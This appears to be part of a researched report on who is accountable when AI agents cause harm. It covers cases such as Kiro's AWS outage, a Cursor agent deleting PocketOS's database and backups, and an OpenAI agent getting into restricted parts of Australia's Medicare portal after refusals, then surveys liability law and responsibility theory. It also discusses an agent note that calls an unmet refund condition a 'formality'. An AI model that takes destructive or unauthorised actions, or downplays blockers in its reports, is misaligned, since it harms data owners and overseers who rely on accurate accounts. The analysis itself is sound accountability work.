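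Replit ran the platform and was best placed to hold a log of the agent's commands, but the public discussion relied mostly on Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's posts. Most urgently, Lemkin lacked a reliable statement, from a source other than the agent, about whether he could undo the deletion.

### Kiro at Amazon, December 2025

In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people because AWS never published its internal report on the cause. PC Gamer adds that, according to these people, engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

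Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described a brief interruption in one of its 39 regions to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon didn't state in the post how long the interruption lasted or when AWS's engineers noticed it.

The two explanations are compatible, because a badly configured role explains why a deletion was possible and an agent's choice could explain why it happened. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same error but points out that an agent made this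 one.

Responsibility depends partly on whether Kiro needed approval before it acted. An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default and that users configure what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If that default was on, somebody approved the change, perhaps without understanding what it would delete, and investigators should look at what the engineer saw before approving. If it was off, they should find out who changed the setting and why. The approval log and the history of Kiro's settings would show which happened, but Amazon has published neither.

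The companies and newspapers disagree on how many incidents there were. In its post, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower statement, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something failed elsewhere inside Amazon, but outsiders can't check.

Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the affected service, so no client had a contractual right to the records. Amazon has an interest in how people judge Kiro, and the unnamed sources may have interests too. After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This addresses the permission problem it identified, and would also involve a second person before an agent could delete anything.

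### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS supplies car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent deleted the production database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database. Both were stored with Railway, a cloud provider.

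PocketOS noticed the data loss quickly because its customers depended on the data for their daily work. The next day its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long account of a single request to Railway and the 30 hours that followed. Particle News, an aggregator, reports that the company first had to use a three-month-old backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway initially indicated that it could not recover the data but later restored it.

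The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked it to explain itself. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. In Crane's account, as The Verge summarises it, the agent found that two credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed such deletions. Railway's records could confirm the deletion, its time and the token used, but not that the agent was trying to fix a mismatch.

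Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that, in his view, markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation puts part of the blame on PocketOS, writing that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. In Crane's account, the agent was working on a test system when it found a powerful token, which would make the company's mistake leaving the token within reach rather than deliberately letting the agent into its live system.

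A record of the token's origin would help to decide between them. It would have to include who created the token and why, which operations it permitted, and where PocketOS stored it. Railway's log of the request is a poor substitute, because Railway may not have been able to tell the agent from an authorised employee.

It was also unclear who was responsible for stopping an irreversible deletion. Cursor could have made its agent ask first, PocketOS could have restricted the token, and Railway could have delayed the request. Railway responded by broadening its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, while Tom's Hardware found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Such a delay protects a client even when nobody knows who or what sent the request.

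### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions that it was supposed to answer from published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one question concerned government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests for data, but the agent gained access to non-public parts of the portal, copied internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not engaged the agent. OpenAI and the Australian government both say they have found no sign that the agent reached patients' records.

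Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. The dates in this account divide the 88 days between the access and the portal's shutdown into periods according to who knew about the access.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, as far as is known |
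| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI, and from 11 September the agency's security team |

Some reports date the access to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Time zones probably explain why other reports give different dates, since early morning in eastern Australia is still the previous day in California. Companies that compare logs after an incident can avoid this confusion by all recording times in UTC.

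During the first 54 days, OpenAI had a record of the run but had not examined it. It found the access only because it began reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, occupies around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The records were therefore of little use to Services Australia until OpenAI searched them, largely with its own models.

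The agency's systems did not detect the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without his company's email. Services Australia did have logs, and after the notice its staff searched them to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported.

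### A notice without a named recipient

OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon said at the hearing that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

OpenAI emailed the notice at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The agency had rated the impact as low, which may explain the delay. Its head of information security explained that the agency had first worked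 on verification and mitigation.

The email was in effect a handoff with no next owner, and it waited for the next daily check. Calling the agency's 24-hour security centre directly would probably have saved at least a day.

In the notice, emailed on 10 September, OpenAI also wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated much the same assurance, while agency staff were still checking their own logs. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The first claim may have been an honest account of an unfinished review. But finding no evidence of access does not establish that there was none, and such a finding is useful only if readers know who looked, in which records and up to what date. The briefing should have included those details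 with the assurance.

### What remained disputed in Australia

OpenAI's review also identified activity at three other public bodies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially called those interactions "entirely normal" and said they involved only public information. But OpenAI later said that the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's system had returned configuration data and operational logs, and that it was unclear whether some information from Victoria's health department should have been accessible. An agent's logs can show what a system returned, but whether the agent was entitled to it depends on the owner's access policy.

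In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and apologised for its response. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the aggregator HeadTopics, the federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Although everyone agreed that OpenAI should have acted sooner, it was less clear who was supposed to start a formal inquiry into what its agent had done.

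The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It did not publish the findings, so the review's conclusions about the agency's failure to detect the access are still not public. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another recommendation is to explore protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, which might encourage them to report before they have all the facts.

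OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the official announcement contains no deadlines and doesn't define when a model is out of control.

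The starting point of any reporting deadline will matter as much as its length. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which allowed it to report a later case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. If a 48-hour limit had applied to the Medicare portal case from the moment of discovery, Services Australia would have received the notice by about 14 August. If the 48 hours had started only when OpenAI finished checking the facts, the notice might have arrived no earlier than it did. Under either rule, 54 days would still have passed before anyone looked at the run.

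## Who is legally liable for the agent's action?

Anyone who wants compensation for an agent's mistake has to sue a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and make contracts. Software is neither, so the agent can't be sued, and it has no money to pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day have their own legal status, but the EU never adopted the idea.

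In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, but the vendor that supplies it may be.

### Four grounds for a claim

| Ground | Who can use it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Usually only the parties to the contract | The other side broke a promise, which caused a loss |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | Carelessness that caused harm |
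| Product liability | In the EU, only human beings | A defect that caused certain kinds of damage; carelessness is irrelevant |
| Regulatory duty | A public authority, and injured people if the statute allows it | A breach of the statute |

Negligence law in many countries restricts claims for pure economic loss, which is lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Most mistakes by a refund agent cause this kind of loss, so contracts matter more for refund agents than for delivery robots.

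### The customer organisation

The organisation an end user deals with is usually the easiest party to sue, because the user knows its name and often has a contract with it. The best-known example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund in time, but Air Canada refused it.

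Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had therefore committed negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it carelessly made a misleading statement on which Moffatt reasonably relied. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including $650.88 in damages. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88.)

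Missing evidence also hurt the airline. Its contract defence failed because it didn't produce the terms it relied on. It gave no figure for the bereavement fare either, and Rivers inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped its case.

The decision has little formal weight because the tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia and its decisions don't bind the courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. In a message to a mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from existing liability for pre-programmed tools. Other courts may well agree that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. But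 no vendor was a party to the case, so the decision gives no guidance on how a vendor and its client should share a loss.

Electronic-transactions law addresses the related question of whether a company is bound by an agreement that its software made without any employee reviewing it. In the United States, section 101(h) of the E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract is not invalid solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act leaves attribution to other law. If the retailer gave the agent its credential and made the agent available to shoppers, it would struggle to deny that the agent's acts were its own. A promise of a €480 refund in the chat might bind the retailer despite the €200 limit, because the shopper can't see the limit.

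### The vendor

The vendor usually has no contract with the people its client serves. *Mobley v. Workday*, a US employment case, tests one way of holding a vendor liable anyway. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

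The discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday, meaning the company and not its software, could plausibly be such an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court reasoned that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. The court also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the plaintiff, Mobley, continue with claims of disparate impact, which concern neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group.

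In May 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, this lets Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join, while Workday can present its evidence later. In March 2026 Mobley filed a third amended complaint, and Workday asked for permission to appeal early, arguing that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. When Chang's essay appeared in September 2026, the agent theory had survived a motion to dismiss, but no court had found that the software discriminated.

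The main objection to the theory is that a principal must be able to control its agent, and employers can't inspect how Workday's software scores people. Chang, who defends the theory, replies that a right of control is enough even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract. Chang would not apply the theory to vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database without scoring.

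The retailer has much the same control over its support agent. But a court could not simply apply *Mobley* to the coat refund, because the theory depends on the words "any agent" in employment statutes.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, has ruled out the defence that an AI agent acted on its own since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, which would include the model developer, the vendor and the retailer.

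The section doesn't create a new ground for claims. The claimant still has to show, for example, that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, sets out this general rule. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

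If the coat case had happened in California, the vendor couldn't defend itself by claiming that the model chose the word "formality" autonomously. It could still argue that the retailer's screen hid the scan status, or that nobody could have foreseen that a staff member would approve without looking at the order. Either argument would need evidence of what the staff member saw.

### The model developer and the employee

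A retailer that buys a finished agent usually has no contract with the model developer. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the retailer would have to show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness, rather than the vendor's instructions, led to the misleading note. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of model matters, but they don't show that any developer was careless.

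Outsiders seldom have a reason to sue an individual employee, because the employer is normally liable for mistakes at work and has more money. Some US courts have also protected employees directly. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), a federal appeals court refused to hold individual supervisors liable under discrimination law, partly because they have limited resources. Workday relied on *Miller*, but the court hearing Workday's case found the two cases different, and Chang argues that *Miller*'s reasoning doesn't extend to corporate vendors.

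The retailer might try to recover the €480 from the staff member who approved the refund. German courts limit such claims. An employee owes nothing for slight negligence and usually only a share of the loss for ordinary negligence. Approving a refund based on the agent's note would probably count as slight or ordinary negligence.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. The new Directive lists software as a product, and under its recitals this includes software that customers use over the internet. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, so the vendor would be the manufacturer of the support agent, and the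 model developer could be liable for a defective component. A company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a product also counts as one, so a retailer that puts its own brand on the vendor's agent risks being liable too.

Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A vendor that controlled a later software update also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect first arose in that update.

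Companies cannot claim under the Directive, and people can claim only for certain losses.

| Loss | Does it give a right to compensation? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, except for data used for professional purposes |
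| Pure economic loss, such as a refund that never arrives | No |
| Privacy infringement or discrimination | No |

Suppose the retailer also prints photographs on shirts, and the agent deletes a shopper's stored wedding pictures. The shopper could claim the cost of restoring them, but she would have no such loss if she had a backup or the retailer restored the files. If the agent instead charged her twice for a shirt, she would have to rely on her contract.

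### When a company withholds the log

A shopper who has seen only a chat window can hardly prove that the agent was defective. The Directive therefore lets her ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate and consider trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, and a long raw log would not satisfy that requirement.

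If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The shopper still has to prove that her pictures are gone. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The defendant may rebut either presumption.

Disclosure covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A vendor that deleted the log on its normal schedule, before anyone complained, has arguably not failed to disclose anything. This seems to reward companies for keeping very little, but the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the shopper shows that it is likely and faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for instance because of technical complexity. A vendor without a log would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

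### How far countries have implemented the Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order disclosure from defendants and from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. In a case against the vendor, the court could therefore demand records from the model developer. If the developer refused, it could face penalties, but the court could not presume a defect because of the refusal. The developer may, however, withhold its own trade secrets, which could cover much of what an investigator wants to see.

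Many other countries are behind. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries, including Germany, had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. In Ireland, the responsible department expected to meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that no draft law had appeared by 4 December.

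A directive does not normally impose duties on private companies until a country has implemented it. If Spain is late, a shopper there may have to rely on the old national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

The United Kingdom isn't bound by the Directive. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI systems as products too. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the final report should follow in late 2027.

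The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over whether to revive such rules.

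Italy acted on its own with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. The decree gives people harmed by an AI system a right to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. This may help in some cases that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

### Provider and deployer duties under the AI Act

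The AI Act assigns duties by role. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, prepare technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and have it assessed before sale. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and report serious incidents. Both have logging duties. A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The coat agent probably isn't high-risk, so none of these duties would apply.

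The Act provides for fines and for orders by public authorities, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to damages. A breach can still help her in court, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.

### What indemnities and liability caps do

Companies often agree in advance who will pay for which losses. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain events, such as claims by end users. A liability cap limits what one party must pay the other, often to the previous year's fees. Contracts may also exclude some losses altogether. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent.

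Suppose the retailer pays the vendor €24,000 a year, and the vendor's liability is capped at that amount. The agent leaks the data of 2,000 shoppers, and the vendor is at fault. The shoppers sue the retailer, and a court awards each of them €100, an amount that Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 for people who had only lost control of their Facebook data. The retailer owes the shoppers €200,000 but can recover at most €24,000 from the vendor, so it must bear at least €176,000 itself.

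The cap doesn't reduce what the shoppers receive, because a contract generally can't take rights away from someone who isn't a party to it. For product liability, the Directive also prohibits contract terms that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the others.

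The Directive allows one exception among companies. A manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek recourse from that supplier. The injured person can still sue the supplier directly.

An indemnity is also worth no more than the vendor can pay, so a retailer that relies on one should ask what insurance the vendor has. The retailer must also be able to show that the indemnity covers the loss. If it covers "errors of the agent" but not "errors of the client's staff", the coat case doesn't fit clearly into either category.

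### The coat refund in court

In the coat case, the retailer lost money and the shopper did not, so the retailer's most obvious claim is against her. If she never posted the coat, she has both the coat and the €480, and must give one back.

If she posted the coat and the carrier lost it, she may owe nothing. Under EU consumer law, a shopper can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. The retailer may then hold back the refund only until it receives the goods or the shopper proves that she sent them, whichever comes first. In Germany, the seller also bears the risk that a return is lost in transit. The retailer's rule about the warehouse scan can't override these rights. The retailer might therefore have owed her the €480 anyway, in which case the misleading note only made it pay early.

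If the shopper does owe the money but can't pay, the retailer could seek it from the vendor. Whether that works depends on what the vendor promised. A promise to follow the retailer's refund rules, or to report denied requests accurately, would support a claim, but a promise that the service will be available 99.5% of the time would not. The vendor would reply that the retailer's own employee approved the refund and the retailer's own system paid it, and a court could reduce the damages for that reason.

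The other legal grounds add little to the retailer's case. Its loss is purely economic, which makes a negligence claim difficult. The retailer can't use the new product liability rules because it is a company, it lost only money, and the agent was already in use in October 2026.

The retailer would probably write off a single case, because lawyers would cost more than the coat. If the agent had sent the same kind of note in 300 cases of €480 each, the loss would be €144,000 and the contract terms would be worth arguing about.

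### If the agent discloses a shopper's data

Suppose instead that the agent's email to the shopper contains another customer's name, address and order history. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover this infringement of the other customer's privacy, but the GDPR gives her a right to compensation for financial loss and distress. She must show actual damage, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that an infringement alone is not enough.

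The retailer is the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. It avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In *GP v juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid liability just by blaming a person who acts under its authority, and blaming its software is unlikely to work either.

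The vendor is a processor, meaning it handles data on the retailer's behalf. It is liable to the customer only if it breached the GDPR's specific duties for processors, such as keeping data secure, or acted against the retailer's lawful instructions. If both companies are liable, the customer can claim full compensation from either. If the model developer processes the text for the vendor, it is a processor too, and the vendor is liable to the retailer for the developer's failures.

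The regulatory duties apply in addition to her claim. The vendor must tell the retailer about the breach without undue delay. The retailer has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority can fine either company, but the customer doesn't receive the fine.

The record of the order lookup would help the companies settle their shares of the liability. If the agent asked for the right order and got the wrong customer's details, the fault was probably in the retailer's system. If the agent asked for the wrong order, the vendor would probably bear more of the blame, though the retailer would still have to justify giving the agent a tool that could open any customer's order.

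## How should responsibility be divided among those involved?

The retailer probably won't sue anyone over €480, but it still has to decide whom to question, what to change, and whether to blame the staff member who approved the refund. Liability law offers limited help because it mainly determines who pays. Philosophers and social scientists have described several ways responsibility can disappear or fall on the wrong person, and some fit the coat case well.

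### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, wrote about the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Two common responses are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame everyone collectively. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each person separately, by whether she helped cause the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

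In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) explains why many excuses for causing harm fail. "Someone else would have done it anyway" is no excuse, because everyone else could say the same and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance excuses an executive only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, she need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. "I had no choice" usually means that all the options were bad, so a fair judgement must specify which options the person had.

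Thompson admits that judging people one by one has a limit. Even after an investigator has found everyone's mistakes, the harm may be much greater than those mistakes combined would seem to justify.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. She identified many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. All four could arise in the coat case. For example, the vendor might describe the misleading note as an unavoidable quirk of language models, and the staff member might blame the agent.

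### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004. We normally hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does. If the machine learns, they may be unable in principle to predict its behaviour, and Matthias concluded that they then can't be morally responsible for it. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, so he doesn't seem to regard the gap as a reason to excuse them.

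Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, examine how limits on predicting and explaining a learning robot's behavior affect moral responsibility and liability. It helps to separate the two because a company can owe money for harm it couldn't have predicted, as manufacturers do under product liability law, even if no one deserves blame.

### The moral crumple zone

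Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for failures over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas a person who takes the blame in this way protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters in the pipes. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish objects that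 this focus on the operators hid the role of the people who had designed the control room and run the plant, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

### Which description fits the coat refund

The coat refund is clearly a case of many hands, since seven parties had some part in it.

The case is a poor example of a responsibility gap. By Thompson's standard, the vendor only had to foresee that a model might play down an unmet condition, even though nobody there could have predicted that the agent would use the word "formality". Models' tendency to play down such conditions was known in 2026. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a model called a missing approval a formality in almost the same way.

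If the retailer closes the case as "human error", the staff member becomes a moral crumple zone, like the operators at Three Mile Island, who also acted on misleading information. But if her screen displayed "No warehouse scan: do not pay" in large letters, she deserves some of the blame.

### Should the deploying organisation answer for everything?

The retailer chose to use an agent, gave it access to orders, and presumably saves money as a result. If the retailer is held responsible for everything, a shopper with a complaint never has to find out which of several companies made the mistake, and the retailer has a strong reason to test the agent before buying it. Thompson notes a similar argument, that organisations should be held responsible because they are best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms.

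However, the retailer can't rewrite the vendor's instructions or retrain the model. If the retailer always bears the loss, the vendor has less reason to improve its notes, and its other clients will keep receiving the same ones. Defenders of the rule can reply that the retailer can answer to the shopper for everything and still recover its losses from the vendor. That works for a large chain that can negotiate its contract, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. The rule therefore works well for dealing with shoppers, but it doesn't settle how the companies should share the loss.

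### Should responsibility follow control?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame someone for an event she couldn't influence. If each party answers for the part it controls, the duty also falls on someone who can fix that part. Donna Wilczek of Basware summarises this view in ITPro: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The vendor would answer for the note, the retailer for its order system, and the staff member for the decision she was able to make.

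Responsibility is hard to divide because systems often fail in the handoffs between their parts, as happened when the note about the coat passed from the vendor to the retailer. Mirsky and colleagues point out that connecting agents and tools doesn't establish who is responsible for a subtask. Nian and colleagues add that when several agents jointly cause a result, an investigator may have to reconstruct a network of contributions instead of a single chain.

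The best answer is to treat each connection as a part with its own owner. Someone must be responsible for the format of the handoff note, and someone for the screen that displays it. Thompson's advice to describe the outcome precisely also helps, because it is much easier to say who was responsible for a note format with no field for open blockers than for "losing €480".

### Should the party best able to prevent or insure the loss bear it?

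Economists who study law often recommend that a loss fall on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, called the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose the vendor has 200 retailers as clients. It could add a list of open blockers to every handoff for €30,000, or €150 per client. Alternatively, each retailer could pay €2,000 to make its order system check for a scan before every refund, a total of €400,000. If both measures prevented the same losses, the vendor should bear the losses, because it would then have a reason to pay for the cheaper measure.

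If nobody can prevent a loss at a reasonable cost, the party that can most easily insure against it should bear it. An insurer can spread the cost over many customers and may require safeguards before covering an agent.

The two measures don't prevent the same losses, though, because a staff member can overlook a blocker on a list, while the order system's check stops the payment whatever she does. Identifying the cheapest cost avoider often takes an investigation. The approach can also seem unfair, because the party that pays may have done nothing wrong. A careless company with good insurance may feel little pressure to improve.

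The complaint about fairness is weakened by a point Thompson (2004) makes in *The Problem of Many Hands*: one official can be more at fault than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation. Paying needn't be an admission of guilt. The insurer can keep the insured company careful by making it pay the first part of every loss. But a rule about payment doesn't require anyone to explain the note to the retailer, so it can't be the only rule.

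### Should every agent have one named human owner?

"If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make, also in ITPro. With a named owner, the retailer knows whom to call when the agent goes wrong, and the owner knows in advance that dealing with it is her job. This resembles what Thompson calls prospective design responsibility. After a failure, an organisation appoints particular people to monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame for the next failure, however many others contributed.

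The obvious danger is that the retailer appoints a scapegoat before anything goes wrong. A junior manager who is named on a form as responsible, but can't change the refund limit or see the vendor's logs, is a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

Hvizdalova says the owner must have the authority to change or suspend the workflow. Thompson adds two requirements, independence and knowledge, and warns that they can conflict because people often learn how an organisation works from colleagues they then hesitate to criticise. The retailer could check whether the owner could have stopped the agent's refunds yesterday without asking anyone, and whether she had the information to know when to do so. If not, the real owner is whoever she would have had to ask.

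The opposite mistake is to name nobody. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding judgements about individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks an analysis that leaves out individual decisions is a poor guide for people making future decisions. If the retailer's report on the coat blames only "the process", readers won't learn who has the authority to change it.

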